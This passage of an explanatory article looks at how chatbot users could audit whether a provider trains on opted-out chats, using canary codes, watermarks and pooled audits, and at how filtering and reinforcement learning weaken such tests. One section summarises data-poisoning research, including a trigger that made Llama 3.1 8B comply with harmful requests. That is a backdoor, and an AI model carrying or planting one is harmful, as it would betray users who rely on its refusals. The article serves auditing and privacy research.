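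Exposure was higher for harder puzzles. In the screenshot task, the median exposure after four appearances was 3.05 when the researchers shifted each letter and digit of the code by four places, and 8.76 when they also reversed the order of the characters, compared with 14.29 for hidden codes. But the researchers expect a model that can already solve a puzzle to behave more as if the code were visible, and current chatbots convert binary numbers easily. If the chatbot works out the answer in a hidden chain of reasoning or with a calculator tool, the code may also be in its context before the reply begins, so it would again be copying the code.

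If the puzzle is too hard, the chatbot will sometimes get the code wrong. The user shouldn't discard only those conversations, because the chatbot may decode codes such as 1234 correctly more often than others, and the remaining codes would then no longer be a uniform sample.

Asking the chatbot to invent a locker code solves the memory problem better, because the code is new information in the reply, much like the hidden codes that GPT-OSS-20B learned within 16 appearances. But the code is then no longer drawn uniformly at random, because chatbots produce some numbers more often than others.

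The user can restore a random draw by having the chatbot invent codes in 100 separate chats, each about a different fictional person, then choosing one chat at random to keep and deleting the other 99. The user would then test whether the kept code ranks unusually high among all 100 when each code is scored given its own question. Because the choice was random, the user again knows the test's false positive rate. However, a provider that ignores opt-outs may also train on deleted chats, in which case it would have trained on all 100 codes and the kept one wouldn't stand out.

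Programmers can also write the chatbot's side of a conversation, because software that uses a chatbot through an API typically sends the earlier exchange, including the chatbot's replies, with each new message. A user could therefore insert an invented reply such as "Your new locker code is 7304", with the code drawn uniformly at random and mentioned nowhere before it. If the provider trains on every reply in the exchange, the model has to predict the code without having seen it. If the provider trains the model to predict only the last reply, or only replies that its own model wrote, the inserted code is part of the input but the model isn't trained to predict it. An outsider can't tell which of these the provider does.

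## What do deduplication and filtering do to a planted string?

Researchers studying memorisation put their canaries straight into the training data, but a user's canary must first pass through the provider's data preparation, which discards most conversations and edits some of the rest. The survival rate is the share of planted conversations that reach the training run with the canary intact. Providers don't publish the figures needed to calculate it, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a provider samples 5% of eligible chats. Deduplication leaves 90% of the sampled canaries intact, quality filtering leaves 80% of those, and the removal of personal data leaves 30% of the remainder. The survival rate is then about 1%.

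### Which conversations get in

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its Playground. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts per user, removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another, and filtered personal data out of the training prompts. It also divided the data by user, so all of some customers' prompts went into the validation and test sets, which the model doesn't train on. An auditor who had planted a thousand canaries from one account would have got at most 200 into the dataset, and possibly none into the training set. Spreading the canaries over many accounts reduces both risks.

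The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, and hired labelers wrote the replies. So a code that a user had planted in the chatbot's replies would have disappeared, even if OpenAI had used the prompt. The process is more than four years old, and today's is probably quite different.

### Removing repeats

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced two methods that several developers have since adopted. The method for exact repeats joins the dataset into one string, takes the text from each position to the end, and sorts these endings alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Endings that start with the same text, such as ana and anana, are next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds the repeats. When two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the method cuts that run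 out of one of them.

Removing repeated passages of at least 50 tokens cut 7.18% of the tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. It cut only 0.76% from a collection of single news sentences, because 90% of those sentences were shorter than 50 tokens. A planted string such as "My locker code at the climbing gym is 7304" is also too short for this method to detect, but a 100-token passage that a user pastes into every chat is long enough.

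The method for near-copies compares whole documents. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number of distinct runs in both. Comparing every pair this way would take too long, so an algorithm called MinHash turns each run into a number, keeps the smallest numbers as the document's signature, and compares signatures. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the chance that it flags a pair with overlap s is

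1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which is 99.5% at an overlap of 0.8 and 1.6% at 0.6. A further check confirms a match only if fewer than about a fifth of the tokens would have to change to turn one document into the other.

Suppose a user sends a 100-token message twice, changing one token in the middle the second time. The two messages share 91 of 101 distinct runs, an overlap of 0.90, so the method would almost certainly discard one. If the user instead puts the same 12-token sentence into two unrelated 300-token chats, the overlap is about 0.01 and the method keeps both.

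Deduplication can remove even a unique canary. *RedPajama* (2024), an open collection of 113 billion web documents, marks exact repeats with a Bloom filter, a compact record of documents already seen. The developers set its error rate to 1%, so deleting the marked documents also removes some unique ones.

Researchers who clean chat logs sometimes use stricter rules. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) removed exact repeats of users' text and also filtered out opening templates, identified by seven-word sequences that occurred more than 100 times in a collection. In one collection, these and related rules reduced 168,805 English conversations to 145,740. The locker sentence contains two seven-word sequences before the code. If a few hundred auditors copied it from the same instructions and opened their chats with it, this rule could delete all their canaries,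 so it is safer for each auditor to write their own sentence.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, grouped prompts by meaning and kept one from each group. If the locker sentence is the whole prompt, that rule might remove a second copy even if it is reworded.

### Why repetition works against the user

Repeating a canary makes a model more likely to memorize it, but also makes the canary easier for deduplication to remove. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. They also compared a model trained on C4 with one trained on C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. A million samples from the first model contained 1,427,212 distinct training passages, while a million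 from the second contained 68,090.

If a canary behaves the same way, cutting ten copies to one could raise the number of replies a text-only test needs from 300 to 300,000. A test based on log-probabilities might be less affected. The score that used a reference model had an AUROC of 0.88 without deduplication and 0.87 with it. But this score covered only passages that the models had reproduced, and Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few passages a deduplicated model still reproduces are unusual, so a typical canary would probably not be among them.

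The copyright traps in CroissantLLM give a more direct estimate of how much deduplication reduces detectability. Exact deduplication would leave about one copy of each trap, and single copies were barely detectable even when they were 100 tokens long.

### Filters for quality

Many developers also discard text that looks like rubbish. They often measure this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. *RedPajama* sorts its documents into three groups by their perplexity under a model of Wikipedia text, and a developer can leave out the highest-perplexity group.

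A short code barely changes a chat's perplexity. If a 200-token chat has a perplexity of 20, adding a random four-digit code raises it to about 20.3. Adding 80 random keyboard characters, perhaps 60 tokens, raises it to about 41. A longer code can give stronger evidence, but it also makes the chat more likely to fail the filter.

Making a canary strange, like repeating it, can make it easier to detect but also more likely to be removed before training. The easiest canaries to detect in the Gemma experiments were emails that turned into nonsense in several languages. Most such emails would fail the rule used in *RMGAP*, which dropped every prompt that contained characters outside English text and common scientific notation.

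*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested marks made of invisible characters on reconstructions of several developers' cleaning software. One reconstruction removed seven specific characters, and the others left every mark in place. The researchers add that some of this software may give text with invisible characters a low quality score and discard the whole text. A survival rate measured only on the remaining text would therefore be too high.

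### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Removing personal data is probably the greatest threat to a classic canary, because it targets locker codes, phone numbers and passwords. According to Constantin, OpenAI runs a version of its Privacy Filter on user data before training to remove names, contact details and account numbers.

OpenAI released a public version of the filter in April 2026. It is a small language model that labels each token in a text as ordinary or as part of one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace the labelled text with a placeholder. OpenAI's announcement reports that the filter found 98% of the personal data in a standard benchmark, and that the company uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy workflows. In the announcement's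 example email, the filter replaced a project file number, 4829-1037-5581, with "[ACCOUNT_NUMBER]", so it can remove a random number even if the number doesn't identify a person.

The filter's model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers random-looking strings more directly. In a test on software code, the filter found 96.5% of the real passwords and keys, measured by tokens, but a quarter of what it labelled as secret was not secret. OpenAI warns that the filter may also mask harmless hashes. It could therefore mask natural identifiers in old chats, since many of them are hashes.

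OpenAI also tested the filter on short synthetic examples, with a clue such as "my home landline number" before the value, after it or nowhere. The share it found depended heavily on the clue:

| Type of data | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Secret | 36% | 71% | 42% |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Address | 21% | 41% | 37% |

The locker sentence puts the clue before the code. If the filter treats the code as a typical secret, the canary has about a 29% chance of surviving. Putting the code first, as in "7304 opens my locker at the climbing gym", would raise that to about 58%, but it makes a worse canary because the model would have to predict the code before the clue appears.

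Disguising the number does not reliably hide it from the filter. When OpenAI's testers spelled digits out as words, the filter still found 67% of the personal data. It found 69% when they gave the data a false description, such as calling a gift card number a series of dice rolls.

A user can do better by testing the canary with the public filter, which runs on a laptop. They could run all 10,000 versions of the sentence through it, keep the codes it doesn't mask, and draw the canary's code from those. The false positive rate is still known because the user shortens the list before the draw. No source describes this procedure, and OpenAI's internal version of the filter may mask different things.

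Masking can also hide a real violation. If the filter replaces the code and the provider then trains on the rest of an opted-out conversation, the provider has broken its pledge, but the model was never trained on the code.

### Copies that are not quite copies

Users can try to avoid deduplication by planting copies that differ slightly. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested such "fuzzy" traps on CroissantLLM. They generated 100-token passages and made ten versions of each, replacing a few tokens with plausible substitutes predicted by a language model. They hid the ten versions in a public-domain book and fine-tuned the model once on 100 such books.

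Ten identical copies gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. With four tokens replaced in each version, the AUROC was still 0.87. But two versions could still share a run of about 61 tokens, which the 50-token rule would catch. Spacing the replacements evenly shortened the longest shared run to about 41 tokens and lowered the AUROC only to 0.86.

The books contained 8.7 million tokens, so these traps were much easier to detect than they would be in a pretraining run. The comparison between near-copies and exact copies is more likely to hold elsewhere. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) repeated it on four other models. A near-copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed at least 0.60 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

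A model can memorize a passage by piecing it together from overlapping fragments, which is called mosaic memory. This depends mainly on shared wording. Paraphrases contributed 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization as exact copies did, and those that kept more of the original words contributed more. A user who wants to repeat a canary should therefore keep most of the words around the code and vary the rest of the chat.

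Near-copies survive deduplication in real datasets too. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, whose developers had already removed almost half of the original data as near-identical documents. They chose passages that still occurred about 1,000 times and estimated that each had another 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Applying the 50-token rule as well would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits.

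Fuzzy traps can have a known false positive rate if the user chooses at random which ones to plant. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers tossed a fair coin for each trap. A user could write 1,000 passages, prepare ten versions of each, and plant all ten versions of one randomly chosen passage. The other 999 passages would serve as decoys, and the ranking lemma would apply. But computing the score requires token probabilities, so users can't run this test on most of the strongest commercial models.

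### Facts about an invented pie

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated a set of facts instead of a passage. They invented a dish called the Heritage Pie and had a language model list about 50 options each for its country, protein, vegetable and fruit. They then picked one option at random from each list, which gave Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model wrote many different texts about the pie.

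To test the filters, they added 25 of these texts to a dataset of 10 million tokens. The longest phrase the texts shared was "The Heritage Pie is a", and no two were similar enough for the near-copy method to remove either. In an alternative design that repeated one 100-token passage, exact deduplication removed about half of the copies.

Cui and colleagues also built a filter that a dishonest provider might use. It looks for short sequences whose frequency and predictability are unusual for the dataset. Random strings and repeated passages stood out clearly, but the pie texts did not. The pie texts should also pass the Privacy Filter, since a recipe fits none of its eight categories, but nobody has tested this.

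The facts can survive later training and show up in ordinary replies. The researchers continued pretraining OLMo 7B on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 texts about the pie, then fine-tuned it on trivia questions. The model then answered questions about the pie correctly 76.5% of the time. But the pie texts made up about 0.5% of the added training data, a share no chatbot user could reach. A user who describes the pie in a chat would also face the copying problem in supervised fine-tuning, because the chatbot's reply would take the facts from the user's message.

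Because the facts are chosen at random, this test has a known false positive rate. Suppose the user asks one question about each fact and counts only the model's most frequent answer. A model that has no information about the draw has a 1 in 50 chance of naming the right country for each fact, even if it answers "France" for every pie. Its chance of getting all four right is 1 in 6.25 million.

Cui and colleagues instead compared the model's accuracy for the real combination of facts with its accuracy for random combinations. They reported that the real combination scored 15.78 standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, the probability of such a result by chance would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁵. Four choices from lists of 50 produce too few combinations to justify a probability that small. Ranking the real combination among the alternatives avoids this problem.

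*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proves a limit on false positives for a mark spread over a whole dataset. The method reliably detected fine-tuning on marked data, and the signal could persist when developers used only part of the data or lightly edited the text. Because the mark is spread over a dataset, the method suits a company with many documents better than a person with a few chats.

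### Hits and misses after filtering

Filtering lowers the true positive rate of a random canary but doesn't change its false positive rate, because the ranking lemma holds for an innocent provider however it prepares its data. A dishonest provider could hide that it trained on users' conversations by deleting everything that resembles a canary, but this wouldn't cause false positives either.

Suppose a user reports training only if the canary ranks first among 10,000 codes, and this test detects 20% of the canaries that reach the training run. Before the test, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider trained on the conversation. If every canary survives filtering, a positive result raises that probability to 99.95%, and a negative result lowers it to 44%. If only one canary in ten survives, a positive result still raises it to 99.5%, but a negative result lowers it only to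 49.5%.

Lower survival weakens the evidence from a hit more when the list of codes is short. With 100 candidates, as in the flowerpot test, the same drop in survival reduces the probability that the provider trained on the conversation, given a hit, from 95% to 74%, because real hits become rarer while false ones remain as common. A user who expects heavy filtering is therefore better off drawing the code from a long list.

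## What if conversations are used only for reinforcement learning or to generate synthetic data?

Even a canary that survives every filter can go undetected if the provider uses the conversation only for reinforcement learning fine-tuning (RLFT) or to make synthetic data, because neither use necessarily trains the chatbot to reproduce the user's text.

### What the reward changes

Suppose a provider uses this prompt in RLFT: "My locker code at the climbing gym is 7304. What should I bring to my first class?" The provider discards the original reply. The model writes several new ones, and a reward model scores each. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training program then calculates for each reply

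advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last reply more likely and the others less likely. If only the last reply recommended chalk, the model becomes slightly more likely to recommend chalk. The model never has to predict the code 7304 in the prompt, and if a reply mentions the code, the model has copied it from the prompt.

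A provider can also use conversations to train the reward model, but the chatbot learns from the reward model only through one score per reply. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested how much text a model memorises this way, using about 3,500 synthetic Python programs and a Gemini model with 1.8 billion weights. After direct fine-tuning on the programs, the model could complete 17.6% of them almost word for word when a control model could not. When the programs were used to train the reward model instead, it could do this for only 0.9%. In a separate test of prompts used in reinforcement learning, the model memorised fewer than 0.5%, even after 70 passes through the data.

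These figures count only text that the model writes out, so a ranking test might find weaker traces. They also depend on the training method. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Pappu and colleagues found that two Gemma models trained with one such method memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs. A user who clicks thumbs up can't tell which method the provider uses.

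Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, seem to contradict the low figures for reinforcement learning. They prompted open models with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models readily reproduced data from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But they counted matches in meaning, and estimated that matching by characters would have found at most a tenth as many. In one match from the supervised data, the model reproduced a maths problem and its correct answer but changed the numbers in all four wrong answers, and a canary test depends on the model reproducing arbitrary numbers like these.

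A prompt can still leave a trace in how the model behaves. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. They tested whether the trained model solved a given problem more often than its earlier version did, and whether it wrote differently. This distinguished training problems from others with an AUROC of about 0.8. Detection was weaker for problems that the earlier version already solved reliably, which makes sense because when every reply earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. The test requires the model's weights, the earlier version and an answer that can be checked, which the question about the climbing class doesn't have.

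Providers could remove even this trace by limiting each prompt's influence on training and adding noise, as *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes. A provider might do this to protect users, but it would also make a broken pledge harder to detect.

### Teaching a habit instead of a string

*Behavioral Canaries*, by three Google researchers, proposes planting a habit that a model can pick up through reinforcement learning. The study addresses a narrower issue than whether a provider trained on a conversation. It lets a compliant provider train on the user's question, the reply and the rating, but not on the document the user supplied.

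Suppose the auditor uploads a lease with "[Protocol Marker: K7Q2]" inserted after its first sentence. The auditor asks when the rent is due and tells the model to put ZXYPRKLMQST after the first clause of its answer if the document contains this marker. The auditor then rates answers that contain this signature slightly more favourably.

The researchers simulated the ratings. Normally, a decent answer had a 60% chance of approval and a poor one 40%. If the document contained the marker, including the signature raised that chance by about ten percentage points, and omitting it lowered it by the same amount. They also kept the average reward for marked and unmarked documents about equal, so that the reward model would not learn to favour marked documents.

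After training, the auditor takes new documents, leaves out the instruction and asks each question with and without the marker in the document. The score for each document is

log p(signature | marked document, question, start of answer) − log p(signature | unmarked document, question, start of answer)

A positive average means that the marker makes the signature more likely. Subtracting the second term removes any general liking for strings of capitals.

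The researchers trained 50 compliant and 50 violating models for each of two tasks, with canaries in 1% of the training examples. For comparison, they tested an ordinary text canary, a string of ten random tokens in the document, on 30 models of each kind.

| Test | AUROC | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural canary, answering questions | 0.756 | 67% |
| Behavioural canary, summarising meetings | 0.762 | 60% |
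| Text canary, answering questions | 0.537 | 10% |

The behavioural canary clearly did better than guessing, unlike the text canary, although the interval around its 67% detection rate runs from 33% to 77%. If an auditor starts out thinking a violation is 50% likely, a positive result raises that to 87% and a negative one lowers it to about 27%. But if only one provider in twenty breaks its pledge, about three quarters of positive results would be false.

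The habit was weak. In the question-answering task, the average score was about 0.08, so the marker made the signature only about 8% more likely. The reward model had learned a much stronger preference, with a difference of 0.48 between the rewards. The researchers calculate that 17% to 23% of this preference reached the final model, depending on the task. This is only a rough comparison because it divides a difference in log-probability by a difference in reward, which have different units. The researchers attribute the weakening to the penalty RLFT imposes on a model for moving too far from its starting point.

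The effect weakened when canaries made up 0.5% of the examples and nearly vanished at 0.1%. These are percentages of the filtered data. One percent of a large provider's data could be far more than one user could supply.

An outsider would also have trouble computing the score, because it requires log-probabilities, which the strongest commercial models mostly no longer reveal. The researchers suggest counting signatures in generated text instead, but detecting an 8% increase would take roughly 120,000 replies with the marker and as many without it, even if the model wrote the signature in 1% of its answers. A string like ZXYPRKLMQST would normally appear far less often, so the test would need even more replies.

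On ChatGPT, rating a reply also overrides the user's opt-out for that conversation, so a positive audit result might only show training that the user had permitted. The auditor needs a service whose promise not to train on a conversation still applies after the user rates a reply.

### Could random triggers give a known false positive rate?

The researchers set the threshold so that about five of the 50 compliant models exceeded it, which gives the 10% false positive rate in the table. An outsider cannot train 50 compliant versions of a commercial chatbot, and a threshold from small research models may not suit a large one. Even for the models in the study, 50 is a small sample, so the true rate at that threshold could plausibly be from 3% to 22%.

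A random draw could supply a known false-positive rate, as it does for the flowerpot, without anyone having to train a compliant model. No source reports trying this with behavioural canaries, so the following is inference. The auditor lists 1,000 markers, draws one at random and puts it in every planted document. When the next model appears, the auditor scores all 1,000 markers, using the same test documents and signature each time. If the draw had no influence on the model, the planted marker has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ranking in the top ten.

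This rate applies to a pledge that covers the whole conversation. If the pledge covers only documents, the Google design needs to change, because the added instruction names the marker and a compliant provider may train on the instruction. Its model could then favour the planted marker without having trained on any document. The auditor could avoid this by writing "if the document contains a protocol marker" in the instruction and making sure the reply doesn't repeat the marker, so that the draw affects only the document.

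The ranking test's detection rate is unknown. The model might learn to write the signature after any protocol marker, which would raise the decoys' scores along with the planted marker's. This wouldn't cause false accusations, but it would hide real violations. Markers that look less alike might help.

An auditor could also plant six markers, randomly matched with six signatures. There are 720 possible matchings, so if the choice of matching did not affect the model, the actual matching has at most a 1 in 720 chance of scoring highest. Comparing full matchings cancels out any bias toward a particular marker or signature. But each pair would get only a sixth of the planted examples. If the planted examples made up 1% of the training data, each pair would make up about 0.17%, close to the level at which the signal nearly vanished.

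### A share of the data or a number of documents?

When the Google researchers lowered the share of canaries, they presumably lowered the number too, so we can't tell from their results which one matters. An auditor would need far more canaries for a large dataset if the share matters, but not if only the number does.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two for pretraining. They studied backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data.

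The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Similar triggers mostly didn't set off the behaviour, which is encouraging for a test that compares a planted marker with decoys.

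If chats worked the same way, a few hundred people who each planted one conversation could test even a very large provider. Fewer than 250 might be enough, because an auditor with log-probabilities needs only a measurable change, not the visible gibberish an attacker needs. The 100 documents that failed as an attack may have caused such a change, but Souly and colleagues didn't test for it.

The number may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Pretraining directly rewards the model for predicting the gibberish, but in RLFT the model must write the unusual reply itself before training can reward it. The Google researchers therefore used a forceful instruction, and they warn against signatures that the model would almost never write on its own. Pappu and colleagues also point out that an earlier attack through human feedback had to poison a relatively large part of the reward model's data.

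The figure of 250 counts only documents that reach training. If 1% of planted chats pass the provider's filters, the auditors would have to plant 25,000. Documents that end in random tokens would probably pass less often, since quality filters are designed to catch such text. The models in the study also trained on only about 20 tokens per weight, and many commercial models probably train on far more.

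Later training may also erase the behavior. In a test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the stages that turn a model into a chatbot.

### When only generated text goes into training

A provider can make synthetic data from conversations in two main ways. It can show a model real chats and ask for new versions, or it can fine-tune a model on the chats and have that model write similar ones.

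In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews, news articles or pairs of short sentences, adding canaries of up to 50 words. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers tested whether an auditor who saw only the synthetic dataset could tell which canaries had been in the original.

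The most successful test estimated how likely each canary was by counting pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text, then compared this estimate with estimates from reference models' synthetic text. When the canaries were ordinary texts, each repeated 12 times, the test reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for a test with access to the fine-tuned model's own probabilities. In a further comparison, a canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

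As canaries became less predictable, they became easier to detect by querying the model directly, but detection from the synthetic text fell towards chance. The model memorised the strange text but was unlikely to produce it when asked for a film review.

Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending worked better. For film reviews, with 16 copies of each canary, the AUROC was 0.67 for canaries written entirely by a model and 0.76 for those that opened with 30 words of a real review. Real reviews with no unusual ending scored 0.74. Meeus and colleagues suggest that a familiar opening makes the model more likely to begin generating similar text, while the unusual ending makes the canary easier to memorise. Even so, at a false positive rate of 1%, the tests detected only 4% to 10% of the canaries, depending on the design.

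The evidence was in slight changes in wording. On average, 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text if the model had trained on the canary, and 28.0 if it had not. Eight-word sequences from the canary almost never appeared in either case, so a locker code would probably not appear either. A user who expects the provider to generate synthetic data might do better to draw the canary from a list of plausible messages with unusual endings, though this is an inference from the experiment.

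A chatbot user is one step further from the original data than the auditor in this study, because the user sees only the replies of a model trained on the synthetic text. Each step probably removes more traces of that data. If the provider has a model rewrite real chats, an invented fact, such as the ingredients of the Heritage Pie, might survive when the rewritten chat needs it to make sense.

Differential privacy, which formally limits each record's influence on the model, removed the remaining signal. When Meeus and colleagues used it in fine-tuning, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52. The synthetic reviews were still useful: a classifier trained on them was 91.6% accurate, compared with 91.5% without differential privacy. A provider could therefore break its pledge and get useful data without this test detecting it.

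### Marks spread across many words

A watermark might survive where a code doesn't, because its evidence is spread over many words. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called TRACE based on this idea. A data owner has a language model rewrite a dataset using a secret key and SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking method. At each position, the key and the preceding words determine a series of zeros and ones for every possible next token. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, then chooses among them through a knockout tournament in which a one beats a zero. Averaged over all possible keys, the probabilities don't change, so the text still reads normally.

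A model fine-tuned on the rewritten text picks up some of these preferences. The owner asks it questions, collects 100,000 tokens of replies and keeps the 40,000 where the next word was hardest to predict, because the watermark has the most influence there. If the model wasn't trained on the dataset, the average mark should be one half. The test needs only text. It gave significant results for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though some only barely. The p-values ranged from 0.05 to about 10⁻¹⁷².

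The smallest p-values are not believable as false positive rates. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 12 combinations without watermarked training and got no p-value below 0.10, but five were 1.00. A correctly calibrated test would spread the values evenly between 0 and 1, so some assumption behind the formula, such as the independence of neighbouring tokens, must be wrong.

A random draw could fix this too. The owner would draw the key at random, score the same replies with 9,999 other keys and see where the real key ranks. This procedure is an inference from the ranking lemma. It takes computing time but no further questions to the chatbot. The owner's questions must not contain watermarked text, because the model could pick up the pattern from them even if it had never trained on the owner's text. Zhang and colleagues used watermarked text as prompts for some datasets.

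A bigger problem for a single user is producing enough watermarked text. In the TRACE experiments, at least half of the fine-tuning data carried the watermark. Also, a user can watermark only their own messages, and supervised fine-tuning usually doesn't train the model to predict those. The watermark was still detectable in one model, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶, after further training on a collection of 2.94 million unmarked examples. Zhang and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

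*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that needs no planted mark. In its example, an online clinic suspects a company of fine-tuning a model on the clinic's patient conversations. The company may have paraphrased the conversations first, or trained one model on them and used that model to train another. The auditor gives the suspect model blank or generic prompts, uses the replies to create further prompts, and compares about 2,000 replies with the clinic's records. The similarity score combines meaning with word choice, such as how often the text contains "query" or "consult".

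The method had a true positive rate of 95.6% and a false positive rate of 4.4%, averaged over a range of thresholds that worked well. But the false positive rate depends on the decoy datasets. The decoy for the clinic's conversations was a set of medical conversations written by ChatGPT. The decoy for court judgments from Delaware was a set of judgments from Arizona, and the names of the two states were among the most distinctive words. A second clinic with similar patients and a similar writing style would be a much harder comparison, and the study doesn't show how often the method would falsely flag a company that had trained only on the second clinic's records.

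The method also tests for the influence of a whole dataset, typically 7,000 records, on a model fine-tuned for one subject. A company whose support conversations all follow a house style might be able to use it. One person's chats would have little effect on a general chatbot's overall style, and a blank prompt would be very unlikely to elicit them.

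## How large must an audit be to be credible?

The false positive rate (FPR) of a canary test applies to one user running it once. If a million users each plant a code and test the next model at an FPR of 1%, about 10,000 of them will get a false positive even if the provider trained on none of their conversations. Each of them could still truthfully say that a positive result had only a 1% chance of occurring without training.

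### What one positive result is worth

Now suppose that the provider did train on the conversations of 1% of these users, and that the test has a true positive rate (TPR) of 4.2%, which Panda and colleagues measured for a random one-token secret. The sums are:

- 10,000 users × 4.2% = 420 correct positives
- 990,000 users × 1% = 9,900 false positives
- 420 / (420 + 9,900) ≈ 4.1%

A user with a positive result should therefore raise the probability of training from 1% to only about 4%.

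A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If users report training only when their code ranks first among 10,000, a million tests of an innocent provider will produce about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each user's test would need a false positive rate of 1 in 20 million. An eight-digit code allows that, but the model would have to rank the right code first among 100 million.

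The total number of positives is much more informative than any single positive. In the example, 10,320 users get a positive result, compared with 10,000 expected by luck. The standard deviation of the number expected by luck is about 100, so an excess of 320 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. But this works only if everyone reports. If people with positive results were 3% more likely to report than others, an innocent provider would appear to have about the same excess.

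### A pooled audit

A pooled audit avoids this bias by fixing the list of participants before anyone knows a result. No source describes one for chatbot users, so the following design is inference.

The auditors recruit several hundred accounts that the pledge covers. For each account, they write a different sentence and add a code drawn at random from a list of candidates. They toss a coin to decide whether the user sends the sentence or the auditors hold it back. When the next model comes out, they score every code, sent or not, against the other candidates on its list. A code in the top 1% of its list counts as a hit.

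The decoys give each code a known false positive rate. The held-back codes, which are on the auditors' list but in no conversation, help show whether the provider's model learned the codes from that list. If it did, for example because somebody stored the list in a shared document, the held-back codes will score hits too. If only the planted codes score hits, the conversations are the likely source.

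As a positive control, another group of accounts sends the same kind of canary with training switched on. If the provider trains on consumer chats, as its terms allow, the audit should detect some of these canaries. If it detects none, the method probably can't detect training on the other accounts either. The auditors should assign accounts to the two settings at random so that the groups don't differ in age, country or habits.

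The auditors also fix the analysis in advance, including which models to test, the scoring rule, the number of hits that counts as evidence, and how to treat accounts that the provider suspends. If they instead tried 20 scoring rules, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and reported only the best result, the overall false positive rate could be as high as 2%.

An audit also needs a dated log of every account's settings. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, could not establish whether training had been on during two days of work in October, because the settings page showed no history. The log should include each account's country, since the terms can depend on it. Google promises not to use prompts sent through the paid Gemini API to improve its products, and *norregel* quotes terms that extend this promise to free use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland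 and the UK.

Finally, a second team should repeat the audit with its own accounts, sentences and codes. The FPR accounts for chance but not for fraud or a mistake in the scoring software. A second team that shares no staff or software with the first can catch both. The teams should plant their codes at about the same time. If the second waits for the first to publish, the provider may have changed its practices, and a failure to replicate would be hard to interpret.

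### Many coins, one training run

The statistics for such an audit come from *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023), which checks whether a training method is as private as its designers had proved. The classic check requires training a model hundreds of times, with and without a particular example, which an outsider can't ask a provider to do.

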